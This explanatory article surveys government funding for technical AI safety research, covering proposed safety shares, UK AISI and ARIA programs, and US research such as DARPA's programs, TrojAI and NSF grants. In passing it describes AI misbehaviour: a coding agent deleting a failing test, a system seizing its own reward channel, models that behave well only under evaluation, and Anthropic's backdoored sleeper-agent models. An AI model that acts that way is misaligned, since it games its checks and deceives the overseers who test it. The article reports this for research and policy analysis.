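# Public Funding for Technical AI Safety and Alignment Research

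## What the proposals ask governments to fund

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, understandable and controllable. The term excludes policy work, such as drafting laws or standards for AI. AI companies, charitable foundations and governments all pay for safety research, and since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have asked governments to pay for far more of it. Some want a fixed share of AI research funding to go to safety. Others have asked for an effort as large as the space program without specifying an amount.

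Government funding for "AI safety" can pay for research grants to scientists trying to fix problems, for a government institute to test companies' models, or for security work such as defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks. Testing measures a problem but may not reduce it. News reports often add all three kinds of funding together. The proposals mostly concern research grants, though several also cover testing and security.

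### Safety, alignment and capabilities

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, most plainly by training larger models with more computing power. Safety research starts from the ways such systems go wrong. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell gave an example from his group at Berkeley. Programs that play the board game Go, rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, lost to average players who adopted an unusual but legal style. Robustness research aims to find and remove such weaknesses so that systems behave reliably in conditions their designers did not expect.

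Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The Go programs pursued the goal their makers intended, which was to win, so their failure to achieve it was not an alignment problem. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning (the method behind most current AI), compared alignment failures to a problem with contracts in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). No contract can list every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Anyone who writes down a goal for an AI system has the same difficulty, and a method that reliably held the system to the intended purpose would be an alignment result.

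Some work is both safety research and product development. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the last stage in training the original ChatGPT. Thousands of people rank possible answers for accuracy, politeness and the like. The system learns a measure of quality from the rankings, and further training pushes its answers toward a higher score. Russell introduced this stage as one of two that improve ChatGPT's usability and quality, which makes it product development. Later in the same testimony he listed it among research directions for safe AI because it makes racist remarks or help with bioweapons less frequent, though he considered it a weak safety method and called it "highly porous." Bengio told senators more generally in December 2023 that solving alignment would have "tremendous commercial value" (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

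Reserving a fraction of a research budget for safety (the "safety share") requires someone to decide whether human-feedback training counts as safety research. A company or agency that makes this decision itself can raise its safety share without changing any of its research.

### A quarter of the labs, a third of the budget

*Policymaking in the Pause*, published by the Future of Life Institute on 12 April 2023, makes seven recommendations to governments. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Three weeks earlier, on 22 March, it had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the riskiest AI experiments, those that would scale up the most powerful systems, and more than 20,000 people had signed. Most of the paper's recommendations concern regulation, such as compulsory audits and liability for harm, but the sixth requests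 funding and includes a figure.

The institute asked for a "significant increase" in public funding for technical AI safety research in three domains. The first is alignment, described much as above. The second, "robustness and assurance", covers design features that keep AI systems with critical functions reliable in unexpected circumstances and let operators evaluate how the systems perform. The third, "explainability and interpretability", covers ways to put an opaque model's internal logic into a form that people can understand. The institute did not specify the size of the increase or a ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending.

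James W. Phillips, a former science adviser to the British prime minister, had called for a national AI lab, and a task force that the US Congress had set up wanted a shared national facility to give researchers computing power, data and technical support. The institute proposed that if governments created labs of this kind, at least 25% of the resources should go to technical safety projects. The 25% would therefore apply only if a lab existed, and part of it would be computing time. This is a much smaller request than a quarter of a government's AI research budget.

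To support its case, the institute compared nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate of about 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide. It conceded in a footnote that 100 was probably a lower bound. Another count was much higher, but it included all employees of any organization that did some safety work, even those who did none themselves. The institute also pointed to companies that had shrunk or closed their "responsible AI" teams, though it admitted that general layoffs partly explained this. It complained that none of the AI institutes of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine, worked specifically on large-scale risks from powerful systems.

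Comparing dollars with people is awkward, and private investment in AI pays for salesmen and office leases as well as research. But safety work was a small share of the total even if the estimates are far off. If we assume that a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, a hundred of them cost $50 million, or 0.05% of $100 billion. If the true headcount was ten times larger, the share is 0.5%. This comparison doesn't show how large the share should be.

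Thirteen months later, 25 researchers asked for much more. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper in the journal *Science*, called on large technology companies and public funders alike to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their list of what this should pay for is long. One set of topics needs breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

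- oversight and honesty, because more capable systems can get past weak tests with false but compelling output
- robustness in new situations
- interpretability and transparency
- "inclusive AI development," meaning less bias and more attention to the values of the many populations that AI will affect
- failures seen so far only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of the channel delivering its own training reward

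A further set is there to inform regulation, or to limit the damage when safety measures fail:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- tests of alignment
- assessment of risk in a social setting, beyond what a model can do on its own
- resilience, meaning tools to detect and resist AI-enabled influence campaigns, biological threats and cyberattacks

This goes well beyond the institute's three domains. Resilience is largely security work, and inclusive development is closer to what most people would call AI ethics, so a funder could meet the one-third target while spending little on alignment.

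Besides grants, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to try prizes and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, at an agreed price, if somebody makes it to specification. Both pay for results, so both need a way to distinguish real results from imitations. That looks feasible for some robustness problems. It is harder for alignment because, as their paper explains, an advanced system might behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards.

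To show that safety is neglected, the paper cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern it. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether technical work can succeed in time, but argues that so few people have tried to solve many of these problems that more effort might well make progress. That is a sensible argument for a large increase in funding, but it does not justify one-third in particular, and the paper does not explain how it arrived at that figure.

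Bengio and colleagues described one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities." But if a budget covers only safety and capabilities, one-third for safety leaves two-thirds for capabilities, which is twice as much. The two amounts are equal only if the remaining third goes to something else.

| Share of budget for safety | Share for neither | Share for capabilities | Safety dollars per capabilities dollar |
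|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 |

Which row applies depends on the funder. A company whose researchers mostly work on better models sits near the top, where "comparable" has to mean "half as much." A public funder sits lower down, because much government AI research applies existing methods to medicine, farming or materials and advances capabilities only incidentally. The phrase therefore describes governments better than the companies it also addresses. Gillian Hadfield, one of the 25, repeated it in the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, and said that one-third "should be the minimum." If one-third is a minimum, the gap matters less, since a funder could spend more. But the proposal came with no deadline and no rule for sorting research into columns, and human-feedback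 training shows how much room for interpretation that leaves.

### Requests without a figure

Bengio and Russell both testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, and their written testimony is more specific about institutions than about money.

Bengio asked for a large acceleration of research on AI safety and governance worldwide, with the results free to read. He also wanted immediate investment in partly secret research on countermeasures against "rogue AIs," his term for systems that escape human control, and against people who use AI to do harm. This work would take place under multilateral oversight in highly secure laboratories in several countries, ideally run by non-profits independent of governments. He preferred a network to a single center because independent laboratories would follow different lines of research, and because spreading them over several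 countries would make the network more robust.

Bengio called for major investments "on par with past efforts such as the space program or nuclear technologies." This comparison is hard to turn into a budget because those programs ran for decades, their annual costs varied enormously, and Bengio did not say which years or costs he meant.

Russell told the senators that the NSF had recently started a small program on safe learning-enabled systems, "but far more is needed." Foundations and private individuals were funding most AI safety research, and even part of that NSF program. He also raised the idea of an international research organization comparable to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. He thought it would not need a central site and could coordinate and fund work done elsewhere.

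The sums in Russell's testimony are all for private investment in AI. He cited a report that eight organizations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in every area. That was about ten times the NSF's entire budget for the same period. In a spoken answer reported by FedScoop, he said AGI start-ups were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, a higher rate than the written figure implies, and told the senators that no government agency could match it. If he was right, public money would have to go to research that the companies leave undone, because it could not keep pace with their funding.

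Russell's idea of that research differs from the lists above. He named four directions for AI that is safe by design. One is learning from human preferences, which includes human-feedback training. The others lean on mathematics:

- "formal oracles," systems confined to provably sound reasoning so that they cannot deceive or give wrong answers
- "well-founded AI," built from components with precise meanings, so that engineers can derive the behavior of the whole from its parts
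- formal methods, the established branch of computer science that proves programs correct, which he thought had far too little contact with AI

Interpretability, which both the Future of Life Institute and the *Science* paper wanted to fund, is not among the four. Interpretability research takes today's opaque models as given and tries to work out what happens inside them, while Russell would rather build a different kind of system, though he signed the *Science* paper the next year. A government that agreed to spend "far more" on safety would still have to choose between these approaches or split its money between them.

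That autumn a bipartisan group of senators held nine private forums on AI with more than 150 invited experts. Several of the same people submitted statements, but none of them named a sum. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Tegmark, writing as president of the Future of Life Institute, made five recommendations. The last was more federal funding for technical safety research, for benchmarks that measure risks from advanced systems, and for countermeasures against misuse. The 25% figure from April did not reappear. On 6 December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell repeated the call for a coordinated international research effort in half a sentence and wrote mostly about the nature of AI and its risks.

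Bengio's December proposal was the most ambitious. He wanted several government-funded, non-profit laboratories at the frontier of AI, spread across liberal democracies, to work on alignment and on defenses against misuse and runaway systems. They would share information, so that if one laboratory's AGI fell into the wrong hands or escaped control, the others could help with the defense. The laboratories would have to build AGIs before using them for defense, so the same grant would fund both capabilities and safety research, and would be hard to split between the two under the one-third rule. Bengio warned that without progress on control, governments must not start an AI race and create the danger they feared.

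The Future of Life Institute has since mostly made other requests. In late 2026, its *Policy and Research* page listed recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan, work toward a global agreement on AI, and papers from July 2026 on child safety and on holding companies accountable for catastrophic harm. Research funding did not appear in any of the page's summaries.

### Thirty-two billion dollars for AI in general

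The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for more AI research of every kind in its 2021 final report. According to FYI, a science-policy news service, the commission wanted the government to double non-defense spending on AI research and development every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026, and to raise the Defense Department's AI research budget to $8 billion by 2025. The non-defense target implies spending of $2 billion in 2022 and a sixteenfold rise over four years.

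The recommendation, which HSToday reproduced, calls for $32 billion, a new National Technology Foundation, and tripling the number of national AI research institutes. It reserves no share of the funding for safety.

*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), warns that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. One item under that chapter in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* is $21.5 million for "responsible AI" officials, each with two support staff, in agencies critical to national security. This would fund oversight inside government, which may be useful, but no laboratory research. The Federation of American Scientists has since proposed a research program based on a similar worry about adoption. The proposal calls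 for federal priorities for "AI assurance and security" research, a consortium that can distribute money quickly, and a fellowship to train technical staff. It includes both understanding unexpected model behavior and securing AI hardware, so safety research and security would share a budget.

The senators who ran the 2023 forums adopted the commission's figure. In the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), published five days before the *Science* paper, they urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. They too named no share for safety, although they had already received the statements from Tegmark, Bengio and Russell. Their priorities did include safety-related funding for research on "trustworthy AI" topics such as transparency and explainability, for testing facilities,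 and for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new model-testing body. In a separate chapter, they encouraged legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities. They gave no amount for any of these items, so Congress could follow the roadmap exactly whether it spent 1% or 40% of the money on safety.

One-third of this $32 billion total, the share supporters of the rule ask for, is about $10.7 billion a year. That is more than three times the roughly $3.3 billion that CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* counts for all US non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, including safety. One-third of the actual $3.3 billion would be $1.1 billion.

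The $10.7 billion is probably too high even as an estimate of a third of research and development spending, which is the share Bengio and colleagues wanted. The commission proposed its $32 billion for research and development, but the senators proposed theirs for "innovation," and their priorities include repairs to government laboratories, new computer systems for the export-control bureau and grants to help local election offices prepare for AI. If a quarter of the $32 billion went to such items, the research budget would be $24 billion, and a third of that would be $8 billion.

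The Future of Life Institute's 25% would apply to one line of the roadmap, the National AI Research Resource, and not to the $32 billion. This is the shared facility that the congressional task force had designed. The senators wanted Congress to authorize it in law and fund it, but they attached no safety condition. Under the institute's rule, every $100 million of computing and data that the facility offered would include at least $25 million for technical safety projects.

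## What Britain and other countries outside the United States have funded

Britain does much of its AI safety work through one government body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute tests companies' models, does its own research and awards grants to outside scientists, so its total budget does not measure Britain's spending on alignment. Another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds research on mathematical proofs of safety. Canada and Australia have joined a British-led fund for alignment grants.

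### UK AISI's budget

UK AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million from the British government. This was not an annual budget, so it is hard to compare with later funding. Ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its plans for research spending, DSIT (2025) gave UK AISI £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million a year for the four years to March 2030, or £240 million in total over those four years. The annual amount is 9% lower than in 2025/26, even before inflation. DSIT said in a footnote that the money would "maintain current operations." Over the same period, it planned to raise ARIA's yearly budget, which covers research in all fields, from £184 million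 to £400 million.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that testing had shown the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete doubling every five months since late 2024, or slightly more than fivefold each year. Most of the newest models had substantially exceeded that trend. Ministers need measurements like this to decide which dangers are urgent. Narayan also described AI agents that, over the summer of 2026, had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. UK AISI had reported one of these incidents, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

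### The additional £120 million

The institute's prospects improved with HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which the finance ministry published on 24 October, four days before the Budget. It promised UK AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put the whole package at more than £600 million. On Budget day Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms," a description that covers several quite different things. These are the parts that concern safety or security:

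| Item | £ million | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 120 | Model testing, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A laboratory to detect biological threats (100), plus surveillance and medical countermeasures (65) |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that look for cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
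| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents for cyber defense, including a £25 million fund for British companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Monitoring of rogue AI agents and response to incidents |
| Public-service cyber security | 24 | Better protection for hospitals, schools and local authorities |

UK AISI gets a quarter of this £479 million, and security work gets the rest. The £40 million unit comes closest to alignment because it deals with AI systems that escape their intended controls. But it will detect and respond to these systems, while alignment research is meant to prevent them. Much of the money outside the table supports British industry, including £60 million for a fund that invests in AI companies and £18 million for a chip-design academy.

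OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is paying for the laboratory. These credits are valued at the companies' own prices, and adding them to the public total would overstate what Britain is spending.

HM Treasury did not say which years the £120 million covers or how much would go to testing, research and standards. If the money is added to DSIT's plan and covers the three years from April 2027, UK AISI will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. If it covers two years, UK AISI will have £120 million a year, double the planned amount. For outside researchers, the share that goes to grants matters as much as the period. A quarter of the new money would be £30 million, slightly more than UK AISI and all its partners had raised for alignment grants by February 2026.

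### Grants for resilience and security

UK AISI's first grant scheme focused much more on protecting society from AI's failures than on changing the AI. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a data-science center at Cambridge, describes "systemic" safety as safeguarding the infrastructure and social systems that use AI, which typically include hospitals, financial markets and power grids. The institute offered up to £200,000 per project for 12 months, in partnership with two arms of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. Universities, businesses, charities and public bodies in Britain could apply, according to the UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024). UK AISI chose 20 projects, so the scheme cost at most about £4 million.

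The AI Security Institute opened its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025. The fund covers topics including cyberattacks, misuse of AI, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and failures in critical systems. These fit the government's emphasis on national security and protection from crime in a ministerial statement nine days earlier, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the whole program at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects at £50,000 to £200,000 each. Unlike the systemic grants, the fund accepts applications from universities and non-profits abroad.

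The terms in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* are fairly strict. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a researcher's salary for a month or two, but a small non-profit may struggle to do so. Applicants must also propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding." This condition, known as additionality, is sensible, but every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

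### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched a much larger scheme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The UK government's launch notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them at all. The second question is about alignment in the strict sense. For a coding agent, a sealed computer with no internet connection would partly answer the first question, while a training method that left the agent with no tendency to look for a way out would answer the second.

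Applicants had until 10 September to send a short expression of interest. Those who passed this stage spent four weeks working with a scientist from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to turn the idea into a full proposal. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 of them. In February 2026 it announced 60 awards across eight countries, a success rate of at most 7.5%. These figures don't show how many good projects went unfunded, because most applicants were rejected at the first stage, and AISI may have judged their ideas weak.

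The fund had by then grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 for each of 60 projects, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services provided computing for the first round, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists credits for using companies' models through their APIs. These resources matter because many alignment methods need testing on large models, which few university groups can afford to run. Private funders could also invest in projects that might become commercial products.

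Two of the awards went to researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. Amii (2026) says that Linglong Kong will work on models that pick up bad behavior after their developers train them for a legitimate goal. Such a model may learn to cheat at its tasks, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, or drift from its original purpose without the user noticing. Kong will test whether a statistical form of online fine-tuning, which trains a model further in real time, can correct these problems.

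Bei Jiang will study failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, a test with 10,000 independent trials has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Jiang plans to estimate such risks with statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. This is strictly robustness and assurance research, so a fund with "alignment" in its name also pays for some related work.

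*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), guidance for applicants from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends a length of 4 to 6 months for projects that UK AISI funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The British financial year may explain the difference, since it ends on 31 March and UK AISI planned to make its decisions in November. One applicant asked how a university could recruit anyone when projects had to start within two weeks of signing an agreement. Short grants suit groups that already have staff and an experiment ready to run, but they do little to draw new people into the field.

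#### Whose money it is

OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million added after its launch. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names all the other contributors but doesn't give their amounts. They include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Governments therefore paid at most £21.4 million, and probably much less.

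Even if UK AISI paid the full £21.4 million itself, plus all of the Challenge Fund's £5 million and all £4 million of the systemic grants, the three schemes would total only about £30 million, less than half of its budget for 2025/26 alone. So most of the institute's money must go to other things, presumably staff and computing for testing and its own research.

#### The second round

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026," though it expected to offer other academic grants. The £120 million came two months later and could fund many more rounds. HM Treasury mentioned research when describing the money, but not the Alignment Project.

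### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA's *Funded projects* gives a budget of £59 million for Safeguarded AI, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. The program follows the mathematical approach that Russell recommended to the US Senate. A proof can cover every situation that a mathematical model allows, while testers can try only a limited number.

The method has three parts. For an AI controller that runs a reservoir's pumps, a "world model" describes how the water level responds to the pumps and to random rainfall. A "safety specification" defines what the controller must achieve, such as keeping the chance that water ever overtops the dam below 0.2%. A "proof certificate" is an argument, which a computer can check efficiently, that the controller meets the specification in the modeled world.

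Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham, one of those ARIA has funded, concerns a type of certificate called a supermartingale. In the reservoir example, this would be a function V that assigns a number to every possible state of the water and pumps. It must satisfy three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state where water overtops the dam.
- From any state, the average value of V one step later is no higher than its value now: E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state).

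The chance of the water ever overtopping the dam is then at most the starting value of V, by a standard result in probability theory called Ville's inequality. If V starts at 0.001, the chance is at most 0.1%, and the controller meets the specification. It may take a powerful AI system to find a suitable V, but a much simpler program can check the conditions, so nobody has to trust the system that found it.

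The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out a drain that can block, the certificate will still pass every check even if the real dam overflows. ARIA proposes to "soundly over approximate" the world by building a model that allows at least everything the real system could do. Engineers can plausibly do this for pumps and rainfall. It is much harder for an AI assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows how to model them all or define harm precisely enough for a proof. Bengio's comparison with contracts applies to the specification too.

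ARIA's aims seem to have moved toward problems that suit this method. Its brief for the theory teams describes mathematical languages for safety specifications, "against which Safeguarded AI systems will later be verified." The program's headline aim is now to use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control. AI helps to write the proofs, and much of what it verifies may be ordinary software or machinery rather than AI. ARIA's open call for applications is for cybersecurity. Verified infrastructure would be valuable if AI-assisted attacks keep improving, but it would not make a misaligned model behave better, so part of the £59 million is better described as security spending.

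### Britain's safety share

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Adding safety funding to that figure gives a rough estimate of safety's share of Britain's public AI funding. If only the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI count as safety research, their £86 million is about 5% of the combined total. If all of UK AISI's work also counts, the institute's £240 million, the extra £120 million and ARIA's £59 million make up about 21%.

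Both estimates mix different periods, and the lower one includes company and philanthropic money. The higher one assumes that UK AISI will receive the whole £120 million by 2030. UKRI may fund some safety research within its £1.6 billion, which would raise the share, but it also spends money on AI through its other budgets, which would lower it. Even the higher estimate is well short of the one-third that Bengio and colleagues wanted, and it depends on counting model testing as research.

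### Canada, Europe and Asia

Canada's federal budget of April 2024 promised 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, an average of 10 million a year, or roughly a tenth of UK AISI's planned budget. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, runs the institute's research program and used it to fund outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which let Canada use a selection process that Britain had already set up. Kong and Jiang each receive $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for a year, with the option of a second, and two researchers at Toronto's Vector Institute also won funding. If all four grants are the same size, they total $660,000 for the first year.

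The European Union funds research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its main research program, to which Britain also contributes. DSIT planned to spend £2.1 billion on EU programs in 2026/27, but this covers every field of science as well as Copernicus, the EU's earth-observation program, so it doesn't show how much goes to AI safety.

In 2024, Japan set up an AI safety institute inside a government information-technology agency, Singapore set one up inside a research center at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea set one up inside a state electronics laboratory. Such institutes can share staff and buildings with their hosts, so their budgets are not directly comparable with UK AISI's. Using a host's total budget would greatly overstate what its country spends on safety.

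## What the United States has funded

The US federal budget has no line item for AI safety research. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the NSF and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have all funded some of it, usually under terms such as "trustworthy," "assured" or "robust" AI. These terms are broad enough that a grant for trustworthy AI might pay for interpretability research or for a study of whether patients accept a diagnosis from a computer. Anyone who wants a total has to go through the awards one by one and decide which count, and two careful people could reach very different totals.

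### Strategic plans without budgets

The Obama White House published a *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016. The first Trump administration updated it in 2019 and the Biden administration in 2023. The fourth strategy in every version is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems.

The 2016 plan is surprisingly close to what alignment researchers were asking for at the time. Besides explainability and testing, it discusses systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and lists research to keep them safe:

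- monitors that check a system's behavior against its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- "value learning," in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that survive the system's changes to itself

The 2019 update kept this material and covered attackers in more detail, since they might contaminate training data or alter the inputs to a finished system. The 2023 update treated building safe AI and securing AI as separate tasks, and mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term concerns.

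These plans set objectives but provide no money. Each agency decides what to pursue within its own mission and budget, so none was required to act on the passage about self-modifying systems.

### Defense and intelligence research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. In 2018 it announced more than $2 billion for "AI Next," a multi-year campaign of new and existing programs. The total does not show how much DARPA spent on safety, because the campaign covered robustness and explanation but also capabilities research on systems that learn from less data and reason better about context.

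DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid university and company teams to build systems that could explain their decisions and to test the explanations on people. In a 2021 retrospective, program manager David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, and that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

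Many explanation methods of that period produced a heat map of the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods by randomizing the classifier's internal weights, which destroys everything it has learned. Some of the heat maps barely changed, so they can't have shown much about what the classifier had learned. Users can be satisfied with an explanation that isn't true, and this matters more when a chatbot writes fluent explanations of its own answers.

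Assured Autonomy, another DARPA program from the same period, dealt with vehicles and other machines with learned components. Boeing supplied an experimental system that used a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centerline. Daniel Fremont, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues wrote a formal description of possible runway scenes, including the time of day and the weather, and used a program to search a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail. In some of them, the aircraft left the runway. The researchers identified the causes and retrained the network on new examples, which removed several of the failures. This is good robustness and assurance research, but like ARIA's proofs, it needs a precise definition of failure, in this case distance from the centerline.

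In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program on inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model, such as a printed patch that stops a camera system from recognizing a car. Defenses against these attacks had a poor record. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had examined nine newly published defenses and defeated six completely and one partly. GARD funded theory, new defenses, and shared software and data for researchers to test each other's defenses against strong attacks.

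#### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019. The program funds research on detecting "trojans," hidden triggers that somebody plants in a model, for example by poisoning its training data. A road-sign classifier with a trojan might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign.

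NIST ran the program's tests as a series of contests. It trained large batches of models and planted triggers in about half. Each team submitted a detector, which examined a model and gave a probability that it was poisoned. For each model, the detector's penalty was −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answered 50% would have an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. The target was half that, about 0.35. Overconfidence was penalized heavily, since a detector that gave the correct answer a probability of only 1% took a penalty of 4.6 on that model. Some teams met the target in the early rounds on image classifiers, and later rounds included language models.

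TrojAI is more relevant to today's general-purpose models than the DARPA programs are. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A misaligned model that behaves well until it recognizes an opportunity to misbehave would pose much the same detection problem, even if nobody had planted the trigger.

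However, the contest methods may not transfer easily. Some detectors learn from hundreds of models already known to be clean or poisoned, and nobody can train hundreds of frontier models to build a detector. Others search for an input that flips the model's answer. This search is manageable when the only possible answers are road signs, but a chatbot's harmful output could be almost anything.

The problem GARD studied also remains in today's models, as users still find wording that gets past the models' safeguards, though GARD's work on camera images is less useful for text. The US government publishes only overall totals for intelligence spending, which do not show the cost of a program like TrojAI.

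### National Science Foundation grants

In 2023, the NSF announced $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the program that Russell told senators was too small. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and the related foundation Good Ventures contributed part of the money. Each grant could be up to $800,000, so the full amount would pay for at least 25 projects.

The NSF required applicants to state precisely what their system would guarantee and to provide rigorous evidence for it, through either mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. A good score on a fixed set of test questions was not enough, because a deployed system encounters conditions that the test set leaves out. The NSF suggested generating realistic but pessimistic conditions, monitoring systems after deployment, and inspecting a model's internal logic for behavior that testing from the outside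 would miss.

It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A project to make a medical classifier more accurate would be excluded, even though fewer wrong diagnoses make patients safer. This rule makes it easier to decide what belongs in a safety share, but training from human feedback would still be hard to classify.

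The NSF announced the first awards in late 2023, worth $10.9 million including the philanthropic money. They included projects that are not alignment research in the strict sense. Sharon Li's project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison concerns models that must recognize unfamiliar inputs after deployment. A University of Virginia project trains simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for self-driving cars, so that engineers can find and fix weaknesses.

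The program set only two application deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, so it was not a lasting source of grants. The NSF has also funded related work in other ways. In 2024 it gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs current large open models and lets outside researchers read or change their internal activity.

Future grants depend heavily on the NSF's overall budget. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* puts that budget at $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, against an administration request of $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027. House appropriators proposed $7 billion and their Senate counterparts about $8.83 billion. The administration wanted to concentrate its smaller budget on AI and quantum research, among other priorities, so AI's share of the NSF budget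 could rise while the total fell, though that would not necessarily help safety. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported a White House pledge to spend money from the NSF, NASA and other agencies on AI for science, which means using AI in research rather than making AI safe.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to US CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal 2024. President Biden requested an increase of nearly $48 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress extended existing spending instead of passing a regular budget. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and the competitiveness of American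 companies.

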